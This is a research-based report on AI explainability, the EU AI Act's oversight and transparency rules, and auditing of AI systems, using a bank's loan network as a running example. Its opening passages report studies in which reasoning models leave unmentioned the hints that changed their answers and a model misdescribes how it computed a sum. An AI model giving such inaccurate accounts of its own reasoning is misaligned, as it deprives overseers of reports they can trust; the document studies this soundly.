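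In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign of honesty. These models are now old, and current ones may do better or worse.

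A bank could run the same test on a language model that assesses loan applications. It would change only the district, find the cases where the decision changed, and count how many of the explanations in those cases mentioned the district. Two assessors with the same cases should get similar counts. However, the test covers only influences that someone thought to vary, so a model whose explanations always mentioned the district might still omit that the applicant's name affected the decision.

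Researchers can also examine the computations inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in schools. The researchers tested their own accounts by changing parts of the computation and checking whether the output changed as they expected.

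Such work can show that a stated reason is false, and it can support an account of how a model produced one particular answer, but it can't yet rule out other influences on that answer. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also analysed a more interpretable replacement that did not reproduce all of the original model's computations. If they had found no pathway from an applicant's district to a refusal, the district might still have influenced the refusal through computations they could not explain. The result would also apply only to the prompts they had examined.

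Attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model connects each word with others, are easier to read but less reliable. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that the weights often don't match the importance of the words. The weights may also change when a model is retrained. When Caraker and colleagues trained a small language model five times to classify film reviews, the order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad". They treat this as preliminary evidence and do not extend their theorem to language models.

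### Do different groups get equally good explanations?

Veldanda's own experiment tested whether language models explain decisions differently depending on who the decision is about. It used 80 templates, divided equally among hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each template had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic identity, which the name usually signalled. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained the stated decision in both versions, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Software compared each pair on eight measures, such as length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading level.

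Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.86, which are conventionally described as "small" to "large". The explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5.

These figures are much weaker evidence of unequal treatment than they appear. Veldanda measured the absolute difference within each pair, so an explanation ten words longer for a man counted the same as one ten words longer for a woman. Veldanda then tested whether this difference was typically above zero, but an absolute difference is never negative, so it will be whenever explanations vary. The effect size has the same problem, because it is the average absolute difference divided by the standard deviation of the absolute differences. If the signed differences were random noise, normally distributed around zero, this calculation would give about 1.3,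 more than any effect in the study. A better design would also have compared two names from the same group, to show how much explanations vary when the group stays the same.

The signed differences, which show which group got more, are more informative. Only four of the 25 that Veldanda reports were significant, and chance alone would produce about one:

- Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men.
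- They also contained 1.25 more distinct reasons.
- Explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians.
- Their reading level was 0.58 school grades higher.

The comparison by religion used only eight templates. Explanations for racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those for white people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The models differed more clearly, with an average gap in length of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Even if this happens at random, a bank should not want it, because one of two applicants who differ only in name would get almost no explanation.

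Veldanda also tried to approximate faithfulness by asking each model to justify the opposite decision and measuring how much the text changed. Veldanda then instructed two models to ignore personal characteristics or to explain equally well to everyone. These instructions reduced the gap between groups on this measure by 78–95%, but did not significantly reduce the gaps in length, tone or reading level. Veldanda acknowledges that the models may simply have written more generic explanations for everyone. More fundamentally, the prompts told the models what the decision was, so the explanations could not reflect a decision process of the models' own.

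### TRACE and its "explainability debt"

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a score for a whole system instead of a single explanation. The "Explainability Debt Score" is the share of a system's decisions for which even the best available explanation falls below a quality threshold. In the case study, the quality of an explanation is

*Q* = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the variation in a prediction that the eight most important inputs account for. Agreement compares the rankings from SHAP and LIME, and stability compares explanations of similar decisions from one week to the next. A decision adds to the debt if *Q* is below 0.75.

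None of the three components tests whether the explanation is true. A high value on one can also offset a low value on another. Suppose coverage and stability are perfect, and SHAP and LIME rank the same five inputs, agreeing on the order of six of the ten pairs and disagreeing on four. Kendall's tau, the agreement measure, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, or 0.2. *Q* is then 0.5 + 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.76, and the decision passes. Because the score uses the best available explanation, installing more explanation programs could also reduce a company's debt but would never increase it.

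Pathak tested TRACE on one fraud-detection system at an unnamed financial company. The system processed 50,000 transactions a day with a reported accuracy of 98.46%. Each week the company applied the score to a sample of 500 decisions. Over a year the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while accuracy stayed stable. Pathak argues that the company could have predicted a failed audit six months ahead.

The numbers don't support this:

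- The company's limit was 0.25, so a score of 0.23 on the day of the audit was not a breach.
- Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week, which would add about 0.41 over the year. The actual rise of 0.12 is about 0.0024 a week.
- At week 26 the score was 0.17. Rising by 0.008 a week, it would have reached the limit at week 36, not at week 50 as Pathak forecast.

Pathak also attributes 78% of the debt to transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume. If 62% of these lacked an adequate explanation, as Pathak reports, they would account for 7.4 of the 23 percentage points, or about a third. The company oversampled large transactions, but correcting for this does not produce 78% either. Under the sampling plan Pathak describes, large transactions would make up about 47% of the sample and would alone push the score above 0.29.

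The more useful idea in TRACE is to track explanations over time and separately for the highest-stakes decisions, since an average can hide a problem in a small group of cases. A bank could do the same with a better test of faithfulness, but it would still have to choose a threshold. The company in Pathak's case study consulted lawyers, compliance staff and engineers to set its threshold, and another company could reasonably choose a different one.

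### What the papers get wrong about EU law

Pathak, Veldanda, and Caraker and colleagues all present their work as relevant to Article 13 of the EU AI Act, but each misstates the law in some way. Pathak writes in the introduction that since 2 August 2026 the article has required companies to explain individual decisions on demand to regulators and affected people. The European Commission's official text of the article contains no such requirement, and Pathak describes the article correctly in a later section. The article also does not apply yet. When it does, it probably won't cover Pathak's case study, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

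Article 86 covers explanations that let people understand and contest decisions, but Veldanda likewise attributes them to Article 13. The phrase "meaningful information" comes from the GDPR, though Veldanda attributes it to a recital of the Act.

Caraker and colleagues make a smaller mistake when they cite item (ii) of the list in Article 13 for the duty to disclose circumstances that may lead to risks. That duty is in item (iii). They also argue that providers who rely on rankings from a single model fail to meet the article when inputs are correlated. This goes too far, because Article 13 does not require a ranking of inputs. But if the vendor offers rankings as its way of interpreting the output, it would be sensible to warn the bank that the order may change after retraining.

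### Do inherently interpretable models avoid the problem?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can understand, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. People can read what lowered a score directly from the smaller bank's scorecard, without relying on a SHAP estimate that may be wrong, and a vendor can't hide a penalty for the district behind a misleading explanation program.

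This solves the faithfulness problem for a particular model, but it does not make explanations stable. Models A and B are very easy to interpret, with two inputs and two weights each, yet they give opposite explanations. The Lasso, a common method for building simple models, can make the contrast sharper. Caraker and colleagues point out that it tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and give the others a weight of zero. One version of the bank's scorecard might therefore use only payslip income and the next only deposits, so an applicant who reapplied could get almost the same score for an entirely different reason.

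A bank can prevent this by deciding in advance to use payslip income and leave out deposits. The explanation will then be stable because the choice no longer depends on chance. However, the model loses any extra information in the deposits, such as the fact that an applicant's salary never reaches their account.

Simple rules also become hard to understand when there are enough of them. Few people could follow a scorecard with 400 lines, even if each line were clear. A short scorecard can be opaque too, if one of its lines gives 40 points for a good "stability index" that the bank buys from a vendor and cannot inspect.

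Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. Schnurr holds that they regularly predict less accurately, whereas Rudin argues that the difference is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs, such as income and payment history. A lender can find out for its own data by training models of both kinds, interpretable and not, and comparing their accuracy on past loans. Lenders have much less choice for tasks such as reading applicants' letters or answering their questions, because nobody has built a scorecard that can match a large language model at these tasks.

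## Do explanations help people oversee or contest decisions?

Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act works only if overseers, such as loan officers, notice when a score they can interpret is wrong. Under Article 86, an explanation helps a refused applicant only if they can use it to contest the decision. Many controlled experiments have tested whether explanations help overseers, and on average they found a small benefit. Few have tested whether explanations help the people affected by decisions, and most research on that question consists of interviews and conceptual arguments.

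### How much accuracy explanations add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options, such as "approve" and "refuse". Across 7,706 participants, Haag compared people who saw only an AI system's prediction with people who also saw an explanation of it. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If loan officers judge 70 out of 100 applications correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of that size would raise the average to 70.9.

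Even this effect may be overstated, because it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature-attribution methods such as SHAP and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations.

People given both a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no AI support, by 0.52 standard deviations. Some of the more optimistic reports seem to rest on this comparison. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. In one example, accuracy on neurosurgical cases rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the doctors received AI assistance and explanations together, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

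### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

An overall accuracy figure also omits what matters most for oversight. In an invented example, the bank's network correctly judges 80 of 100 applications, and loan officers review all 100.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs the officers accept (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs the officers override (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
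| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 74 | 77 |

The explanations make the officers more accurate because the officers override fewer correct outputs, but they also catch only half as many errors as they did without explanations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

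*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports the most encouraging of the newest experiments. Participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about data, including some wrong statements. Citing the steps of the analysis appeared to lower the ratings of wrong statements, compared with showing program code or no explanation, and tended to raise the ratings of correct ones. Explanations that people can check may therefore help them tell good output from bad, although the experiment measured ratings, not decisions with consequences.

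Explanations that people only read have helped less. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants looked at the explanations and liked them, but their acceptance of the recommendations and their confidence did not change significantly. The study concludes that the explanation worked as "a reassurance cue rather than as evidence to be evaluated".

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a more harmful effect: reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards both led people to believe more of a language model's answers. Participants judged whether eight answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Those who saw the model's reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and their rate of false trust, meaning trust in wrong answers, was 41.9%. Those who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted 58.5%,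 and their rate of false trust was 43.6%. Each condition had only 25 people, so the percentages are rough.

Similar problems arise when people see a model's outputs without any explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, which is when a bank would most want a human to take over, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. In those cases, participants adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

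*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence.

Some studies found that explanations help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes tasks in which the AI and people reading radiology reports were both wrong, but the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction led the readers to the right answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* found in two experiments that explanations of an AI's general logic helped domain experts judge their own ability, so they delegated tasks to it more often and more effectively. This benefit concerns knowing when to hand a task to an AI, which is a different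 skill from spotting its mistakes.

### Feedback may matter more than the explanation

Participants in these experiments rarely find out whether their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks.

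Berger and colleagues measured "synergy", which compares a person working with AI to whichever of the two does better alone. Synergy is negative in both columns of the table above because the network alone would get 80 decisions right. Synergy can therefore be negative even when explanations improve people's accuracy.

When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it was about 0.3, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 of the estimates came from studies with both, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Still, it is plausible that people need to see an AI fail before they can learn from its explanations when not to trust it.

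That experience is hard to provide in lending, because a bank gets no feedback on the loans it refuses and may wait years for feedback on those it grants. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

### Overseers who could see the discrimination

The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Its participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third worked without AI, another third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

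Both models came with explanations based on LIME that graded each characteristic, so a professional using the generic model might see two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers had also told professionals using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these professionals still followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender bias but did not reduce bias by nationality.

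Everyone with AI support saw the grades, so the experiment could not test how explanations affected discrimination. But its results show that professionals may not correct a model's bias even when it is displayed to them.

Blind trust explains this result poorly, because even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to the algorithm, and more willing to follow it when it matched their own preferences. Incentives probably mattered too, because the professionals' pay depended on how well the applicant they chose performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation, which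 an explanation of the score alone would not give them.

### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this as too narrow. A vendor could read it as a duty to put a warning in the manual, but psychologists also trace the bias to workload, tiredness, training and accountability, which the bank controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the bank's duty to assign competent, properly supported overseers should include dealing with the bias. They also object that the Act names no other bias, such as the aversion to algorithms that Gaudeul and colleagues observed. A vendor that warned too strongly against trusting the network could cause officers to reject good scores.

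However, Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves conclude from this that a warning that changes nothing should not be enough.

Experiments with doctors support their doubts about awareness. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse among those who received advice with deliberate errors than among those who received error-free advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them. In an earlier study from 2023, described in EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly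 when the AI's suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

A more specific warning seems to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light showed which advice needed a closer look without explaining ChatGPT's reasoning, and this may be more useful to a busy overseer than reasons for every output.

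### A checklist or an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether the bank complies with Article 14. One is a checklist, which an assessor would use to confirm that the officers had received training and been told about automation bias, and that the system had a stop button. This is cheap, and two assessors would usually agree, but the physicians in both trials would have passed the item on training.

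The alternative is to test the officers themselves by having them review applications for a set period while the assessor records whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Such a test directly measures the human oversight that Article 14 is meant to ensure, but it takes experts to design and interpret, and its results may not apply to another bank or even to the next version of the network. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

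An experiment still needs a criterion for success, which depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to override a correct output. In the invented example, explanations prevented eight needless overrides but let five more errors through. If missing an error is more than 1.6 times as bad as a needless override (8 divided by 5), the explanations did more harm than good. An experiment can't determine this ratio, which may differ between lending and cancer screening.

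Assessors checking for discrimination may disagree about which outputs are errors. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a vendor who specifies that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the vendor's test. A reviewer might still think the selection fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not bind a court to the vendor's threshold.

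Proving afterwards that automation bias affected a particular decision is harder still, because one accepted error could have many causes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert testimony about working conditions and about records such as timestamps. For example, if an officer confirmed 60 refusals in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that the officer had examined them. The ISO/IEC draft on logging only recommends timestamps, so this evidence might not exist. Laux and Ruschemeier also propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The committee drafting the human oversight standard could still include such a reference.

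### What an applicant needs in order to object

A refused applicant may want to change the outcome next time, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls "recourse", or to show that the bank was wrong this time, which it calls "contestability". The letter that cites high debts is good for recourse but almost useless for contesting the refusal, because it leaves out the deduction for the applicant's district.

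*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that contesting a decision means trying to change one that has already been made. If a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the officer interpreted the network's score, which no explanation of the network can reveal. Some information that is not really an explanation can also help. An applicant who learned that the network was very uncertain about their case would have a good argument for a review.

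Even a complete list of factors might not be enough to contest a decision. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that people also need transparency about the decision's rationale, not just about the system. If a bank tells an applicant "We deducted 20 points for your district", the applicant needs to know why the bank considers the district a legitimate reason in order to dispute it. If the bank denies the deduction, the applicant needs records to prove it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classes an explanation that the recipient cannot verify or challenge as a type of "contestation failure", and finds that researchers and regulators have paid far more attention to opacity than to missing evidence or missing routes of appeal.

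The usual argument for explanations is still reasonable. Yurrita et al. (2023) hold that people can meaningfully contest a decision only with solid arguments, and that they need explanations to make them. But there is little direct evidence of how often this works:

- Schmude et al. (2025), in *Better Together*, studied how explanations support newcomers to AI in understanding and discussing public-sector systems. They held eight focus groups and 12 single interviews with 43 people, and two of the groups consisted of people subject to such decisions.
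- Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, describes four interview studies, one of which examined explanation and contestation together.
- *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) explores an interface for explaining and contesting decisions in welfare fraud detection, designed for social counsellors, who could help people use it.

Interviews like these can show what people want to know and where an explanation confuses them, but not whether an explanation makes a wrong decision more likely to be reversed. A large survey experiment by Louafi in France, Germany and Italy compared people with and without an explanation, but it measured whether they accepted the systems. Acceptance is a poor measure of people's ability to contest decisions, because a reassuring letter might increase acceptance while discouraging an applicant with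 a good case from appealing.

### What a standard would have to measure

A standard that required useful explanations would need a test comparing people who receive them with people who do not. To test this for overseers, two groups of loan officers would review the same applications, some with known errors. One group would see only the score, and the other would also see its explanation. The test would measure the share of wrong outputs each group corrected and the share of correct outputs it left alone. The errors would have to include the kind that oversight is supposed to catch, such as an unjustified deduction for a district, as well as simple mistakes like a missing income figure.

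The trial conditions would also have to resemble the job. Half the cases in the ChatGPT trial by Qazi and colleagues contained errors, but a loan officer might see one wrong score in fifty and lose concentration by the afternoon. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials by whether they randomise cases, decision-makers or groups of decision-makers, and by whether they measure changes as people gain experience with the algorithm. Randomising cases is convenient, but an officer who learned from one explanation that the network penalises a district might apply that knowledge to later cases without explanations, and the trial would then underestimate the benefit of explanations.

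To test whether explanations help affected people contest decisions, an assessor could give volunteers fictional refusals, some sound and some based on a wrong figure or an unlawful factor. The assessor would count how many volunteers in each group contested the wrong refusals on grounds that a reviewer then upheld, and how many contested sound ones. A rise in appeals alone would not be a success. The test should use the bank's real appeal procedure and give volunteers only the records that an applicant could obtain.

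Finally, the standard would have to set the minimum improvement required and how much a missed error counts relative to a needless override or appeal. Without those numbers, two assessors could get the same results from the same test and still disagree about whether the bank had passed.

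## Who audits AI systems, and with what access?

What an audit can establish depends on who controls it and what the auditor can see. Even a well-designed test of a bank's loan officers would prove little if the bank chose the cases, marked the answers and published only the good results.

In an internal audit, the bank's own staff check the network. They can usually see everything and can ask for changes before launch, but they report to managers who may already have promised the board that it will launch. In a contracted audit, the bank hires an outside firm, negotiates the scope, pays the fee and often decides what to publish. In an independent audit, the auditor decides what to examine and what to report. A regulator can use legal powers to do this. A researcher can send in invented applications, but will see only the outputs unless the bank cooperates.

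An outside firm can still lack independence from the organisation it audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers who show outsiders non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Public bodies can seek similar influence. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) wanted to try out an audit method on Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system. The city asked for some control over which findings Sewandono published, so Sewandono listed the audit questions but did not collect the answers.

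### When providers can assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Some assessments require a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43* determines which procedure applies.

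| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws | Depends on the law for that product |

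The vendor of the loan network therefore assesses itself. As Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the vendor verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. No outsider has to agree that the network is "sufficiently transparent" before the bank starts using it. An authority can investigate later, but the network may already have scored thousands of people.

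Biometric providers have less freedom for now, because they can assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or, where available, the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue as a substitute. If neither is ready when the requirements take effect in December 2027, they will need a notified body to do the assessment. For systems intended for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

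The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other Annex III categories without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The European Parliament and Council clarified in July 2026 that manufacturers of products with high-risk AI components can still rely on harmonised standards instead of outside assessment if the law for that product allows it. Those manufacturers must also apply standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

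The same regulation changed who appoints the assessor in some cases. A provider can normally choose any notified body. When a system built on the provider's own general-purpose model needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is now generally responsible, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the Commission can take the work away from an assessor that does it badly.

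*Annex VII* of the Act requires a notified body to examine the technical documentation and, where relevant, gives it full access to the training, validation and testing data. The body can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters, subject to trade-secret law, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for its request.

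### Who certifies the management system

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is done through a contracted audit. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier must show that its auditors understand AI and its risks, and must allow enough time for the audit.

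Under the general standard, a certifier that has consulted on a management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. The certifier audits the organisation in two stages before issuing a certificate, returns at least once a year, and repeats the assessment every three years. The bank still chooses and pays the certifier, who could finish the audit without running any loan applications through the network.

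### What each kind of access reveals

Auditors distinguish three broad kinds of access. Black-box access lets them submit inputs and read the outputs, white-box access lets them examine the whole model, and grey-box access covers anything in between. Each could reveal something different about the bank's deduction for living in a certain district.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor might establish | What could stay hidden |
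|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Scores for invented applications | The same applicant scores 58 in one district and 78 in another | Whether the network or a later rule in the bank's software makes the deduction |
| Grey-box | Also logs, samples of training data, and scores before the bank's software adjusts them | The network makes the deduction, and the training data contain few loans from that district | Faults in the parts and records the bank did not supply |
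| White-box | Also all settings, the code and the full training data | A network retrained without the district is almost as accurate | How loan officers use the score |

Black-box access is enough to prove that the bank treats two applicants differently, but it is much less useful for ruling out other problems. Suppose the network badly misjudges one applicant in 1,000. The chance that *n* randomly chosen test applications all miss the fault is (1 − 1/1000)ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 applications and 5% for 3,000. An auditor who knows where to look needs far fewer applications, and examining the training data is one way to find out.

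The auditor also has to know that the bank supplied the right model, since a vendor could offer a test version without the deduction. With access to the logs, an auditor could take 500 applications the bank had already scored, run them through the supplied model and compare the results with the logged scores. Any differences would need an explanation. If the bank also controlled the logs, the auditor would want a second record from someone else.

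White-box access lets an auditor experiment on the model directly. They can retrain it, or use its internal calculations to search for the applications on which a small change has the largest effect, instead of guessing which ones to submit. This access does not make an opaque network interpretable, because the model's millions of settings have no labels such as "district" to show what they represent.

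### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence it supports |
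|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with a few internal documents | No glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The company follows its policies in the areas sampled, assuming it is not actively deceiving the auditor |
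| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Conclusions about the whole company are very likely true, barring sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access, including checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Conclusions hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

At level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. At level 3, the auditor would track the company's use of computing power to look for large undisclosed training runs.

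The levels are also meant to limit what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four kinds, each of which could occur at a bank:

- The auditor checks the consumer-loan network, but a worse network handles mortgages.
- The bank raises its cutoff from 70 to 75 after the audit, so the results no longer describe its lending.
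- The network and a separate fraud check each work well alone, but together they refuse many good applicants.
- The bank protects its public website well but leaves the server that stores the network exposed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

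The scale makes it much easier to say what an audit did not cover. It has not yet been shown that two audit teams working at the same level would reach the same conclusion, and "at least several months" with "grey-box access" could describe very different audits. Some of the paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

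### What frontier developers have agreed to or must do

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside assessment of frontier models. Its safety and security chapter covers providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own tests. A provider can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

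The code treats 20 business days (about four weeks) as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations. That would fit level 1. Access can go deeper than level 1, because evaluators should get what they need for the test, potentially including a model's internals or a version with fewer safeguards. But they evaluate a model, not the whole company, so they could miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally.

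Signing the code is voluntary. The European Parliament and Council note that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. These include evaluating the model, but the Act does not require the provider to hire an outsider to do so.

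Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its capacity is limited because the evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

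California and New York require less outside assessment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

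New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Document | Outside assessment | Access | Closest assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories commit to it, with two exceptions | Whatever the evaluation needs | 1 for duration and scope, sometimes higher for access |
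| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose whether and how they use it | No fixed minimum | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | No fixed minimum | None |

A reader told that an evaluator had "assessed" a model under any of the three would still have to find out how much time the evaluator had, what they saw and who approved the report.

### What happened when New York City required audits

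New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires independent audits of automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to select candidates for jobs or promotion. The auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

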